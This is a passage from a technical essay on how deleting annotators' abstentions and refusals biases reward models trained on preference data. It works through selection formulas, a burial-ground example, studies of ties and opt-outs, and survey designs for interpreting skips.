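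People might hold sacred values anyway because these values make decisions easier. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* argues that they remove the need to make trade-offs, often the hardest part of a decision, and also supply a moral justification. An annotator who refuses on principle might then be avoiding effort and giving a moral reason for it. Leigh Thompson, quoted in Gibson's *Making Sense of the Sacred*, went further in 1998, writing that truly sacred values cannot exist because everyone "has their price". On this view, the annotator who skipped the burial-ground comparison has an ordinary preference that a few follow-up questions would reveal. Asking them might even benefit the annotator, whose values otherwise have no effect on the trained system.

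It is worth checking how many people gave way, however.

In the student interviews, asking for counterexamples changed only about 10% of the absolute answers. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post on Tetlock's earlier research, reports that about 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and adoptions. When Tetlock stipulated that the poor would get vouchers, that everyone would have a high minimum income and that every non-market method had failed, 60% still opposed them. Baron and Leshner themselves cite earlier evidence that protected values are not mere posturing.

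Even when people do give way, that doesn't show that they had a price beforehand. Someone who has never thought of selling their house may name a figure after an hour with a persistent buyer. The figure may be sincere, but it would be strange to say they had it in mind all along. Thompson's argument doesn't show that they had a price either, because it assumes a utility function that already assigns a value to everything, and whether the person has such a function is the point in dispute.

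Reframing can also replace one trade-off with another. If the family must sell the burial ground to pay for a child's operation, the choice is between the land and a life, and agreeing to sell says little about the land's worth in money. Something similar happened in the experiment with counterexamples. When participants with protected values thought of an acceptable exception, they traded like for like in 20 cases, such as species for species, and traded for a different kind of good in only 9. (Earlier questions about like-for-like trades may have put the idea in their heads.)

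The order of the questions also affected the answers. In the experiment on amounts of harm, participants accepted actions that violated their protected values 36% of the time if they rated the actions first, but 18% if they first answered questions about their values. Baron and Leshner find this hard to interpret, but such a large effect at least fits poorly with the idea that questioning reveals a fixed threshold for giving up a value.

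Part of the disagreement is about which values a developer should want. Baron and Leshner think people construct their values through reflection, and would give more weight to the answer people still give after being questioned. This is reasonable, and the experiments suggest that some refusals are rules people would qualify if they thought about them. But an answer obtained by questioning is new data, collected under different conditions from everyone else's. A developer who uses it in place of a skip should record how they got it.

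### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the comparisons and ratings that annotators do complete. They distinguish genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer. A non-attitude is an answer that someone with no opinion gives to satisfy the task. A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever seems salient. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as confusing instructions.

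The researchers looked for annotators who contradicted themselves. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these pairs, 44 of which had exactly the same prompt and response. The researchers classified 25 of those 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator gave an exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

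These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with and the researchers classified them partly by their content. Carelessness could also explain some of them, although Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. Still, the examples make it plausible that forcing annotators to choose would often replace a harmless skip with a meaningless label.

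Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. This is appropriate when an annotator has no opinion about two greetings, but not when one refuses to choose between two prices for a burial ground. The second annotator also has no preference between the replies, but feels strongly about the subject. Showing the same pair again later could help distinguish the two cases, because the first annotator might skip one day and answer the next, while the second would probably refuse each time.

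Excluding inconsistent annotators altogether is riskier. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of annotators gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

### From reason to treatment

An annotator can abstain for several reasons at once, and the log may record none of them. The clues below only suggest a reason, so it is worth asking a sample of annotators why they abstained.

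| Reason for abstaining | Would-be choice | Clue | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad options | Exists, hidden | Annotator rates both replies as unacceptable | Record the rejection, and ask separately which reply is worse |
| Saving effort | Exists, hidden | Skips rise with length or late in a shift | Send the pair to another annotator, or adjust for length |
| Distress | Exists, hidden | Skips cluster by annotator and upsetting topic | Don't press for an answer; assume that the missing answers may differ from the recorded ones |
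| Refusal on principle, where one reply respects the value | Exists, hidden | Annotator objects to what the other reply does | Don't assume that refusers would split like those who answered |
| Near-equal options | Exists, weak | A modest improvement to one reply settles the matter | Use a half-and-half label |
| Conflict between considerations | Exists but weak, or does not exist | Abstention survives a substantial improvement to one reply | Keep the abstention; don't record a tie |
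| Lack of knowledge | Does not exist until the annotator learns the facts | A specialist can answer | Send the pair to a specialist |
| Refusal on principle, where both replies violate the value | Does not exist | Annotator refuses each time the pair appears | Record the refusal as an outcome and leave the choice blank |
| No opinion | Does not exist | Answers to the same pair vary from day to day | Exclude or give less weight, and report how many |

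## Calculating what deletion does to the learned reward

Deleting abstentions can cause three problems. It biases the reward margin when annotators who would choose one reply abstain more often than those who would choose the other. It causes coverage loss when it removes whole comparisons from the training set. It can also leave the reward model with a definite margin between two replies when many annotators had no preference between them. Simple algebra gives the size of the bias and of the coverage loss if the abstention rates are known, but some of those rates do not appear in any log.

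### The selection formula

Bayes' rule has already given the share who choose A among those who answer. The share who choose B follows in the same way:

$$P(Y=0 \mid X, R=1) = \frac{P(Y=0 \mid X)\,P(R=1 \mid X, Y=0)}{P(R=1 \mid X)}$$

Dividing the share for A by the share for B cancels the overall answer rate. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid X, R=1)}{P(Y=0 \mid X, R=1)}}_{\text{log-odds among answers}} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid X)}{P(Y=0 \mid X)}}_{\text{log-odds among everyone}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{would choose A})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{would choose B})}}_{\text{selection term}}$$

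The selection term depends only on the ratio of the two answer rates. If 10% of each side answers, the term is zero, even though 90% of the data is missing. If 98% of one side and 95% of the other answer, the term is 0.03, which is negligible. When answers are rarer, at 10% and 7%, the same gap of three percentage points gives a term of 0.36, more than ten times as large.

A sufficiently flexible Bradley-Terry fit reproduces the log-odds of the answers it trains on, so the selection term goes straight into the reward margin. Suppose that annotators who would choose reply $y$ answer at a rate proportional to some quantity $g(x,y)$. The selection term is then $\log g(x,A) - \log g(x,B)$, and the rewards that best fit the recorded choices are

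$$r(x,y) + \log g(x,y)$$

The part that comes from people's willingness to answer has the same form as the part that comes from their preferences, and nothing in the fit separates them. (When the selection term does not split up this neatly, the fit settles on the closest set of rewards it can find.)

The usual checks do not separate them either. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends evaluating reward models by accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behaviour. Held-out pairs normally come from the same pool as the training pairs, after the same deletions, so a model that has learned the selection term will predict them well and look well calibrated.

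### One hundred annotators and a burial ground

Suppose 100 annotators see the comparison about the burial ground, in which reply A names a price and reply B declines to. Of these, 60 consider the site sacred, and most of those 60 refuse to compare the replies.

| | Refuse | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the site sacred (60) | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Do not (40) | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| All annotators (100) | 50 | 32 | 18 |

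After deletion, A has 32 of the 50 recorded choices, or 64%. The reward margin is $\log(32/18) = +0.58$, and training on it will push the chatbot towards naming a price.

Suppose the refusers would have split like the ten sacred-holders who answered, with one in five choosing A. That would add 10 votes for A and 40 for B, bringing the full count to 42 to 58 and changing the sign of the margin, which would be $\log(42/58) = -0.32$. In that case 58% of the annotators would favour B, the response that declines to name a price, but a reward model trained without the refusers learns to prefer A.

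The formula gives the same result. Of the 42 annotators who would choose A, 32 answered (76%). Of the 58 who would choose B, only 18 did (31%). The selection term is therefore

$$\log\frac{32/42}{18/58} = +0.90$$

and $-0.32 + 0.90 = +0.58$.

As in the earlier example with two communities, the bias arises even though refusal within each group is unrelated to which reply an annotator favours. Among the sacred-holders, 10 of the 12 who would choose A refuse, as do 40 of the 48 who would choose B, so the refusal rate is 83% in both cases.

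All of this is arithmetic except the 10–40 split, which is an assumption that a log of skips can't confirm. The exact split doesn't matter to the conclusion, because the sign flips as long as fewer than 18 of the 50 refusers would have chosen A. A developer would have to ask real refusers on prompts like this one to find out whether so few of them would choose A.

Collecting more data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to −0.32. With 50 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the margin runs from about 0 to 1.15, which might make a careful analyst hesitate. With 10,000 annotators in the same proportions, 5,000 would answer, and the interval would shrink to between 0.52 and 0.63.

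A developer might try to keep the refusals by recording each as half a vote for A and half for B. That gives A 57 votes out of 100 and a margin of +0.28, which is closer to the truth but still has the wrong sign. Adding 25 votes to each side shrinks the margin but cannot change which side is ahead, so half-votes can reduce a margin that deletion has exaggerated but can't correct a sign that deletion has flipped.

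### Ties are less dangerous than refusals

Half-votes make more sense when the annotator finds the two replies nearly equal. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) work out what happens when a forced choice turns such ties into coin flips. They use Rao and Kupper's version of the Bradley-Terry model, which adds a parameter $\theta$ that controls how readily people call a tie. If people follow this model and the developer fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to their forced choices, the learned margin shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign. The error is at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$.

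For example, suppose the true margin is 1 and $\theta = 2$, which means a third of annotators would call two equally good replies a tie. The model then predicts 57.6% for A, 15.5% for B and 26.9% ties. If annotators who see a tie have to pick at random, the learned margin is 0.90, slightly too low. If the developer deletes the ties instead, the learned margin is $\log(57.6/15.5)$, or about 1.31, which is a larger error in the other direction.

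Deleting ties gives exactly the right margin under another tie model, which Davidson proposed in 1970. In that model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of the two preferences, so removing ties doesn't change the odds of A against B. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) compares the two models and finds that they treat wins and ties similarly, so an auditor will probably struggle to tell from the data which one applies. The choice between them affects only the size of the margin, because deleting ties doesn't reverse a preference under either model.

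Data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models, give some idea of the size of the effect. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found that the median tie rate for a pair of models was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% among pairs whose winner took no more than 60% of the decisive votes. Lee measured each margin as the winner's distance from 50%. For a pair at the 10th percentile, one of the closer contests, the margin was 13.3 points with ties dropped and 10.5 points with ties counted as half-votes. Counting ties this way raised the number of judgements needed to detect the difference from 186 to 300. These figures pool votes over many prompts and concern ties, so they can't show how refusals would behave on one contested prompt.

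### When deletion is harmless

Deleting abstentions does not change the margin when the selection term is zero. This happens, for example, when annotators skip long or tedious pairs regardless of which reply they would have chosen.

A low abstention rate limits how much deletion can change the learned reward. If annotators are evenly split on a pair and 2% of them abstain, in the worst case every abstainer would have chosen the same reply. Of the annotators who prefer that reply, 48 in 50 then answer, and the selection term is only 0.04. An auditor can therefore leave most ordinary prompts alone and concentrate on those with high abstention rates.

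Skipping that depends on a reply's position on the screen is also harmless if the developer randomises the positions. Suppose that annotators answer at rate $l$ when they are about to pick the left-hand reply and at rate $r$ when they are about to pick the right-hand one, and that each reply appears equally often on each side. Across both arrangements, those who would choose A and those who would choose B answer at the same average rate, $(l+r)/2$, so the selection term for the pooled data is zero.

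Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, describe a broader exception. They consider a logistic regression that relates a disease to an exposure, with some records incomplete. The estimated effect of the exposure stays unbiased if the chance of a complete record is the product of one factor that depends on the exposure and another that depends on the outcome. In the selection formula, the exposure factor cancels because it is the same in the numerator and the denominator, and the outcome factor adds a constant to the intercept.

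Refusal on principle probably doesn't have this form, because the refuser reacts to what a particular reply does. Swapping the two replies about the burial ground, so that the one declining to name a price becomes A, changes the selection term from +0.90 to −0.90. A constant that depended only on the choice of A or B would stay the same. Bartlett and colleagues also warn that their results need not hold when the regression leaves out an interaction, because the estimate then averages over whoever has complete records. A reward model that ignores the annotator's group leaves out an interaction of this kind.

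Finally, the dependence may be weak. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* quantifies the bias in the threshold case mentioned earlier, where a continuous measurement sets a yes-or-no outcome and also affects whether a record is complete. When the odds of a complete record fell by about 10% per unit of the measurement, the bias was very small, even with very high levels of missing data. The bias grew with the strength of the dependence and the share of data missing. How strongly annotators' skipping depends on their preferences has to be measured, and it likely differs between topics such as recipes and graves.

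### Coverage loss

Some pipelines delete the whole comparison when one annotator abstains, as HelpSteer3-Preference does after a single "neither response is valid" vote. If each annotator independently abstains with probability $q$, a comparison with five annotators survives with probability

$$(1-q)^5$$

At $q = 0.02$, 90% of prompts survive, and at $q = 0.3$, 17% do. If 500 of 10,000 prompts concern sacred goods, and these two rates apply to the ordinary and sacred prompts respectively, about 8,590 ordinary prompts and 84 sacred ones survive. The sacred share therefore falls from 5% to 1%. With three annotators instead of five, 34% of the sacred prompts would survive.

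Independence is a strong assumption, because some prompts put off nearly everyone and others put off nobody. Suppose that half the sacred prompts have an abstention rate of 60% and the other half have a rate of zero. The average is still 30%, but about half of the prompts survive instead of 17%. The survivors include all of the mild prompts but only 1% of the contested ones. An average abstention rate for a topic can therefore hide the near-complete loss of its most contested part, so an auditor should compute survival separately for each prompt.

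Coverage loss and margin bias can also occur together. With the 100 annotators above, half of whom refuse, the burial-ground comparison would be kept only if all five members of a panel answered, which would happen about 3% of the time. The votes would then come only from people willing to answer, and a majority would favour naming a price in about three cases out of four.

Biased margins and too few comparisons are separate problems with separate remedies. If the skips on a topic are unrelated to the choices annotators would have made, the surviving comparisons are a fair sample of opinion and their margins are unbiased, but there may be so few that they hardly affect the reward model. Reweighting annotators would not help with a prompt that has no answers left.

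Comparisons can also be missing before any annotator sees them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models answer everyday prompts and found that a set of four sampled responses usually contained none that expressed traditional values. In their example, someone is struggling with a loss. If the sampled replies are all secular, choices among them cannot reveal that some users would want a spiritual one. Similarly, if every candidate reply names a price for the burial ground, the data contain no information about the preference for declining, however many people answer.

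### How reward models score what they have hardly seen

A reward model scores any text, including replies to prompts whose comparisons were all deleted. Those scores must come from comparisons on other prompts and from the language model the reward model was built on.

A simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$, and training changes only the weights $w$. One training step on a comparison with chosen reply $y_c$ and rejected reply $y_r$ moves $w$ in the direction $h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)$. The margin on an unseen prompt $x'$ then changes in proportion to

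$$\big(h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big)\cdot\big(h(x',A) - h(x',B)\big)$$

When users ask what to charge for a used car, annotators presumably prefer a reply that gives a figure to one that avoids the question. The two replies about the burial ground differ similarly. Unless the features distinguish pricing a car from pricing a burial ground, every such comparison pushes the margin for the burial ground towards A. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) likewise traces training's effect on unseen pairs to the pretrained model's hidden representations. In practice, developers usually train the features as well as the weights, so the real dynamics are more complicated.

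There is some evidence that reward models carry learned patterns across prompts in this way. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a small reward model on summaries. The model's accuracy was 72.3% on familiar text, 70.3% when the prompts were translated into other languages, and 65.7% when the responses were translated. Even random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. This may be robustness, but it also suggests that the model's scores depended little on the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes reward models in general for the same weakness. That weakness would be serious in the burial ground case, where the prompt is what makes naming a price offensive.

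The direction of the extrapolation is less clear. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested favoured direct answers over hedged ones, even when the direct answers were wrong. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty, though the paper also describes a way to reduce this effect. This bias would favour reply A. But many reward models also learn to prefer refusals when a request is unsafe. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 data scored 95.1% on the safety part of RewardBench, which pits refusals against compliance. If the reward model treats the burial-ground prompt as an unsafe request, it could prefer reply B for reasons unrelated to ancestors.

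The choice of base model may matter as much as the preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships, while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement. The Gemma-based models also ranked words about sanctity higher on positively worded questions, but the expected reversal did not appear on negatively worded ones.

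Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between the two families narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and a pair of models by other developers still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved more of the base model. If general preference data on that scale only partly overrides a base model's leanings, 84 surviving comparisons about sacred goods are unlikely to change them much. Two developers who delete the same refusals could get opposite margins on the burial ground because one started from Gemma and the other from Llama. This extrapolates from one-word answers, however, and longer replies may behave differently.

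Standard tests are unlikely to catch any of this. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, note that reward benchmarks cover moral judgement only sparsely. Of the five strong reward models they tested on safety, moral norms and ethical reasoning, the one with the highest RewardBench score, 95.0, came first in none of the three. Small changes of format also had large effects. On short everyday moral questions, that model was right 39.4% of the time with one prompt template and 99.6% with another that stated the instruction explicitly. A single test on sacred-goods prompts could therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so an auditor should vary the wording. The choice of dataset can matter too. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that strong models trained on a weaker model's preference labels can look successful on matching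 data but do poorly on other preference datasets.

The scores also don't show how uncertain they are. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that standard reward models make point predictions and neglect the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. A margin of 0.58 could be based on thousands of relevant comparisons or on none, and the score alone would not show which.

None of these experiments removed abstentions and measured the result. A direct test would train two reward models from the same base, one on all the available comparisons about sacred goods and the other on only those left after deletion, and compare their margins on held-out prompts. The hard part would be getting the held-out labels, because they would have to come from a panel that includes people who normally refuse.

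### Margins where nobody had a preference

The selection formula assumes that each abstainer has a choice they would have made if they had answered. Someone who refuses on principle may have no such choice between reply A and the earlier reply C, which names a higher price. If so, the share of all 100 annotators who would choose A over C is undefined, and there is no true margin for deletion to distort.

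Suppose 50 annotators refuse to compare A with C, and the other 50 choose A by 30 to 20. After the abstentions are deleted, the learned reward margin is 0.41. This may accurately describe the annotators who had a view, but the model would learn the same margin if all 100 had answered and split 60 to 40, and it cannot represent the difference. A developer who reads 0.41 as the opinion of the whole pool is attributing a preference to 50 annotators who never gave one.

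A forced choice makes this worse, because the margin then depends on how people choose when they have no basis for choosing, even if their opinions of the prices stay the same. If the 50 refusers choose at random, A wins 55 to 45 and the margin is 0.20. If they all choose the shorter reply and that is A, A wins 80 to 20 and the margin is 1.39. If A is the longer reply, it loses 70 to 30 and the margin is −0.85.

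Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, formally model people whose priorities conflict. For example, someone who wants an automated rule both to save as many lives as possible and to protect their family may have to choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers. Flanigan and Si argue that forcing an answer at best erases the conflict and at worst prompts an arbitrary reply. Their simulations varied how people resolved their indecision, such as at random or with a consistent bias. A learner that assumed ordinary choices did much worse on some measures and modestly worse on others. The people were simulated, so the size of the losses may not carry over to annotators.

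Even a freely given answer may reflect little or no preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts and found that 91% of the swaps went undetected. This suggests that people would not defend many of their recorded choices, though it doesn't prove that they had no preference, since people can forget a real but mild one. It is therefore odd to treat a recorded choice as solid evidence and a considered refusal as no evidence.

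### What "bias towards contested prompts" can mean

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the constant that all the rewards for that prompt share. It is therefore meaningless to say that deletion biases the reward model for or against contested prompts, if that means the model scores those prompts too high or too low. For the same reason, a lower average reward on contested prompts than on recipes is not evidence that annotators disapproved of the contested prompts.

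The phrase does make sense as a claim about margins, for instance that on contested prompts the learned margin leans towards replies that engage with the question, because the people who dislike such replies tend not to answer. It also makes sense as a claim about the dataset, that contested prompts make up a smaller share of the training comparisons than of the prompts the developer collected. An auditor can check the claim about shares by counting, but checking the claim about margins requires estimating how the refusers would have chosen on each pair where they had a choice to make.

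The arbitrary constants start to matter if a developer compares raw rewards across prompts. Suppose a filter keeps only replies that score above zero. Whether any reply about the burial ground passes then depends on a constant set by the base model and the optimiser, not by any annotator's choice. If none pass, the developer might well conclude wrongly that the reward model has learned to penalise the topic.

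## Collecting comparisons so that abstentions can be interpreted

A log of skips doesn't show how the people who abstained would have chosen. In the burial-ground example, 32 annotators chose reply A and 18 chose reply B, and the 50 who refused might have split 10 to 40, 32 to 18 or 50 to 0. A developer can't tell which split is right by modeling the recorded answers better, because all of them are consistent with those answers. To learn more, the developer has to collect some comparisons differently.

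### Removing the opt-out at random

One design randomly assigns annotators either to a format that allows abstention or to a forced choice. Random assignment should make the two groups' opinions similar, so the forced-choice group shows how the other group would have split if nobody had abstained.

Let $a_F$ be the share of the forced group that chooses A. In the other group, let $a_O$ be the share of everyone, abstainers included, that chooses A, and let $s$ be the share that abstains. Then

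$$\text{share of abstainers who would choose A} = \frac{a_F - a_O}{s}$$

Suppose that, as before, 32 of 100 annotators with an opt-out choose A, 18 choose B and 50 abstain, and that 42 of another 100 choose A under forced choice. The share of abstainers who would choose A if forced is then (0.42 − 0.32)/0.50, or 20%. If the answers had been missing at random (MAR) given the pair, about 64 of the forced group would have chosen A, the same proportion as among those who answered when they could opt out. A clear gap between 42 and 64 is evidence that the answers are missing not at random (MNAR).

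The formula needs two assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that a forced answer is the annotator's would-be choice, which is doubtful for someone with no preference to report. The second is that people who answer when they could abstain would have given the same answer under forced choice. But Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that a no-choice option can affect how consumers decide even if they don't select it. The assumptions can be partly checked. If they hold, neither reply can have a larger share in the opt-out group than in the forced group, apart from sampling error.

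The estimate is also imprecise. With 100 people in each group, the 95% interval around that 20% runs from zero to about 45%. The estimate is even less precise when abstentions are rare, because the formula divides by $s$. If only 5% abstain, a two-point error in the numerator becomes a 40-point error in the estimate. It therefore makes sense to run the experiment on topics with many abstentions and to pool similar prompts, for instance by counting how often people choose the reply that declines to name a price.

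An employer cannot truly force annotators to choose, because they can close the task or quit. If the people who object most leave the forced-choice group, their choices will still be missing from the data, so the developer has to count departures in both groups.

### Coin flips over a kidney

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports a small experiment along these lines. Participants in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, all saw the same 15 pairs of hypothetical patients. Each patient was described by age, drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependent children. Only one kidney was available, and participants read that a patient who did not receive it would probably die within a year. One group of 62 people could choose either patient or "flip a coin", while the other group of 60 had to choose a patient.

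For each pair, the researchers called the patient with more votes the majority patient. This was the same patient in both groups for every pair. They then tested two ways of handling the coin flips. If deleting the flips were harmless, the remaining votes would split in the same proportions as the forced votes. If a flip meant that the patients were equal, counting it as half a vote for each patient would make the proportions match. A chi-squared test rejected both hypotheses (p < 0.01). The last two columns below convert the counts into percentages and reward margins, which the paper does not do.

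| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flips | Minority share of votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out group, flips deleted | 581 | 74 | 275 | 11.3% | 2.06 |
| Opt-out group, flips as half-votes | 718.5 | 211.5 | | 22.7% | 1.22 |
| Forced group | 751 | 149 | | 16.6% | 1.62 |

Measured against the forced group, deletion exaggerates the margin and half-votes shrink it too far, by almost the same amount.

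McElfresh and colleagues stop there, but the formula above can be applied to their counts. If the groups are comparable, 16.6% of the opt-out group's 930 answers, or about 154, would have gone to the less popular patient under forced choice. Only 74 answers chose that patient, so the other 80 must come from the 275 coin flips. About 29% of the coin flips would therefore have gone to the less popular patient, compared with 11% of the decided answers. In this experiment, deleting the coin flips removed a disproportionate share of the support for the less popular patient.

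The 29% is a rough figure. Treating all 1,830 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 39%, but each participant gave 15 of them, so the real interval is probably wider. The p-values also assume independence. McElfresh and colleagues divided participants into two groups but do not say that they did so at random. Their appendix gives the group sizes as 60 and 59, but the vote totals fit 62 and 60. The data do pass the partial check, since both patients had a larger share of the answers in the forced group on all 15 questions.

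The minority share would also be 29% if, when forced to choose, a little under half of the coin-flippers guessed and the rest chose like everyone else. So the 29% is evidence against deleting the coin flips and against treating every one as a tie, but it doesn't establish that coin-flippers hold different values.

Individual questions are more revealing. On the tenth, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did, but 54 of the 60 in the forced group chose the same patient. Only about 38 of the 60 would have done so if the coin-flippers had been guessing, so most of the coin-flippers evidently had a preference and declined to act on it. On the first question, by contrast, 31 people chose one patient, 5 chose the other and 26 flipped a coin, while the forced group split 38 to 22. By the same calculation, about two-thirds of those coin-flippers would have chosen the patient that only 5 people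 chose, although the numbers are too small to distinguish two-thirds from half.

The tenth question also shows a weakness of forced choice. A reward model would turn 54 votes to 6 into a margin of 2.2, even though most people who could flip a coin instead preferred to do so. The Bradley-Terry margin depends on how many people agree, and people can agree on a preference they would rather not act on. McElfresh and colleagues describe such a case, in which the only difference between two patients is that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, which makes the one drink look important, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could.

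### Wording the opt-out

The Moral Machine experiment, an online survey with millions of participants, gave people two options for whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly assigned people in the US and UK to one of two simplified versions. One kept the two options (1,129 people), and the other added a third, which was to treat both groups of potential victims equally (1,223 people). When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of people with two options saved the women, while 97.9% of people with the third option chose equal treatment.

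Here the forced answer is a poor guide to what people want. The 87.7% may accurately show which way people lean when they must discriminate, but almost nobody in the other group wanted the car to discriminate at all. Deleting the votes for the third option would be no better, since only about 2% of the answers would remain. A developer needs both numbers and has to decide whether the trained system should answer the forced question or the one with a third option.

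Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, objected to the wording in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, because the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third didn't. The third could equally have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had run a second study, in which the third option described deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study. The second study also used a different pool of participants, so the wording may not account for the whole drop. Large majorities still supported equal treatment on some features, including 92.6% for gender.

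Awad and colleagues add data from sliders that 585,531 Moral Machine users could set after making their choices. The midpoint of each slider stood for equal treatment. Equality was the most common setting for gender and fitness but not for age, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's first sample wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have biased the results towards those choices.

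An opt-out can also specify an action. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) separates impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics play no part in the decision, from the rule that determines what the car does. The study offered impartial options based on random choice, alternation and inaction, and inaction was the most attractive. "Flip a coin" is therefore an imperfect measure of abstention, because it may attract people who think a lottery is fair and put off people who object to any procedure for choosing between two lives.

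For annotation, this suggests a neutral button such as "I'd rather not choose", with no outcome attached, and a separate button for equally good replies. Annotators who object to pricing a burial ground shouldn't have to record their objection as a tie. The developer can also randomise between two wordings of the neutral button. If the abstention rate differs a lot between them, some abstentions are responses to the wording.

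### Following up on an abstention

A randomised opt-out gives only an average for the group. To learn how a particular abstainer would have chosen, the developer can ask, "If you had to choose, which would it be?" This follow-up, one form of dual response, takes one more click and links each forced answer to the annotator's reason and other choices.

The main risk is that annotators will stop skipping once they learn that it leads to more questions. Asking about a random quarter of abstentions would reduce this risk. Some annotators will decline again, and the form should let them. Others may answer more freely than they would have at first, since their objection is already on record. Comparing the follow-up answers with results from a small forced group can reveal such effects. If the forced group's results imply that 20% of refusers would choose A, and 20% do choose A in the follow-up,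 the follow-up is probably good enough to use alone.

Alternatively, all annotators can choose first and then report whether they would have preferred to abstain. This gives a complete set of choices, but it makes people carry out a comparison before they can object to it. In either order, the pipeline should store the forced answer and the abstention in separate fields, because merging them would make reluctant choices indistinguishable from free ones.

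Short reason codes help with interpretation. A workable set of buttons might be:

- I don't know enough to judge.
- Both replies are unacceptable.
- Each is better in a different way.
- I object to making this comparison.
- Another reason.

There is no button for abstaining to save effort because few annotators would press it. Response times and the position of the task in the shift are better evidence of this motive.

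Economists have long used such codes in contingent valuation, which surveys people on what they would pay for something without a market price, such as cleaner air. Some people answer zero because the good is worth nothing to them. Others answer zero in protest, because they reject the question or think someone else should pay. Rankin and Robinson (2018) review the literature in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies* and cite several studies in which protests made up 50–73% of all zeros. They recommend a "don't know" option and follow-up questions to detect protests.

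They also found that researchers classify the same reason differently. Most studies treated inability to pay as a true zero, but one counted a respondent who couldn't afford the payment "nowadays" as a protester. When people said they found it hard to put a price on something, one study counted their answers as true zeros and others counted them as protests. A developer can limit this problem by storing the reason the annotator selected, without labeling it as a refusal or not. The developer should fix the rule for sorting reasons into refusals and other abstentions before anyone sees how it affects the reward margins, then repeat the analysis with a plausible alternative rule.

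An annotator who finds a task upsetting should have a separate way to leave it immediately, without giving a reason code or answering a follow-up question, and should stop receiving that topic. The developer then learns how often each topic distresses annotators, but not how they would have chosen. The loss matters because those choices may well be MNAR, but pressing annotators for them would be cruel and might not produce useful answers.

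Pay affects all of these measurements. Annotators paid per completed comparison lose money when they skip, so those who need the money most will answer comparisons they would rather skip. Paying the same for a skip removes that pressure but rewards people who skip everything. One compromise is to pay the same only if the annotator has had the replies open long enough to read them and has given a reason. Skips through the distress exit would be exempt from both conditions. Equal pay makes the abstention rate easier to interpret, but it leads to more skips and doesn't identify why anyone abstained. Varying the pay for skips at random would help more, because selection models need a variable that changes who answers without changing what they prefer.

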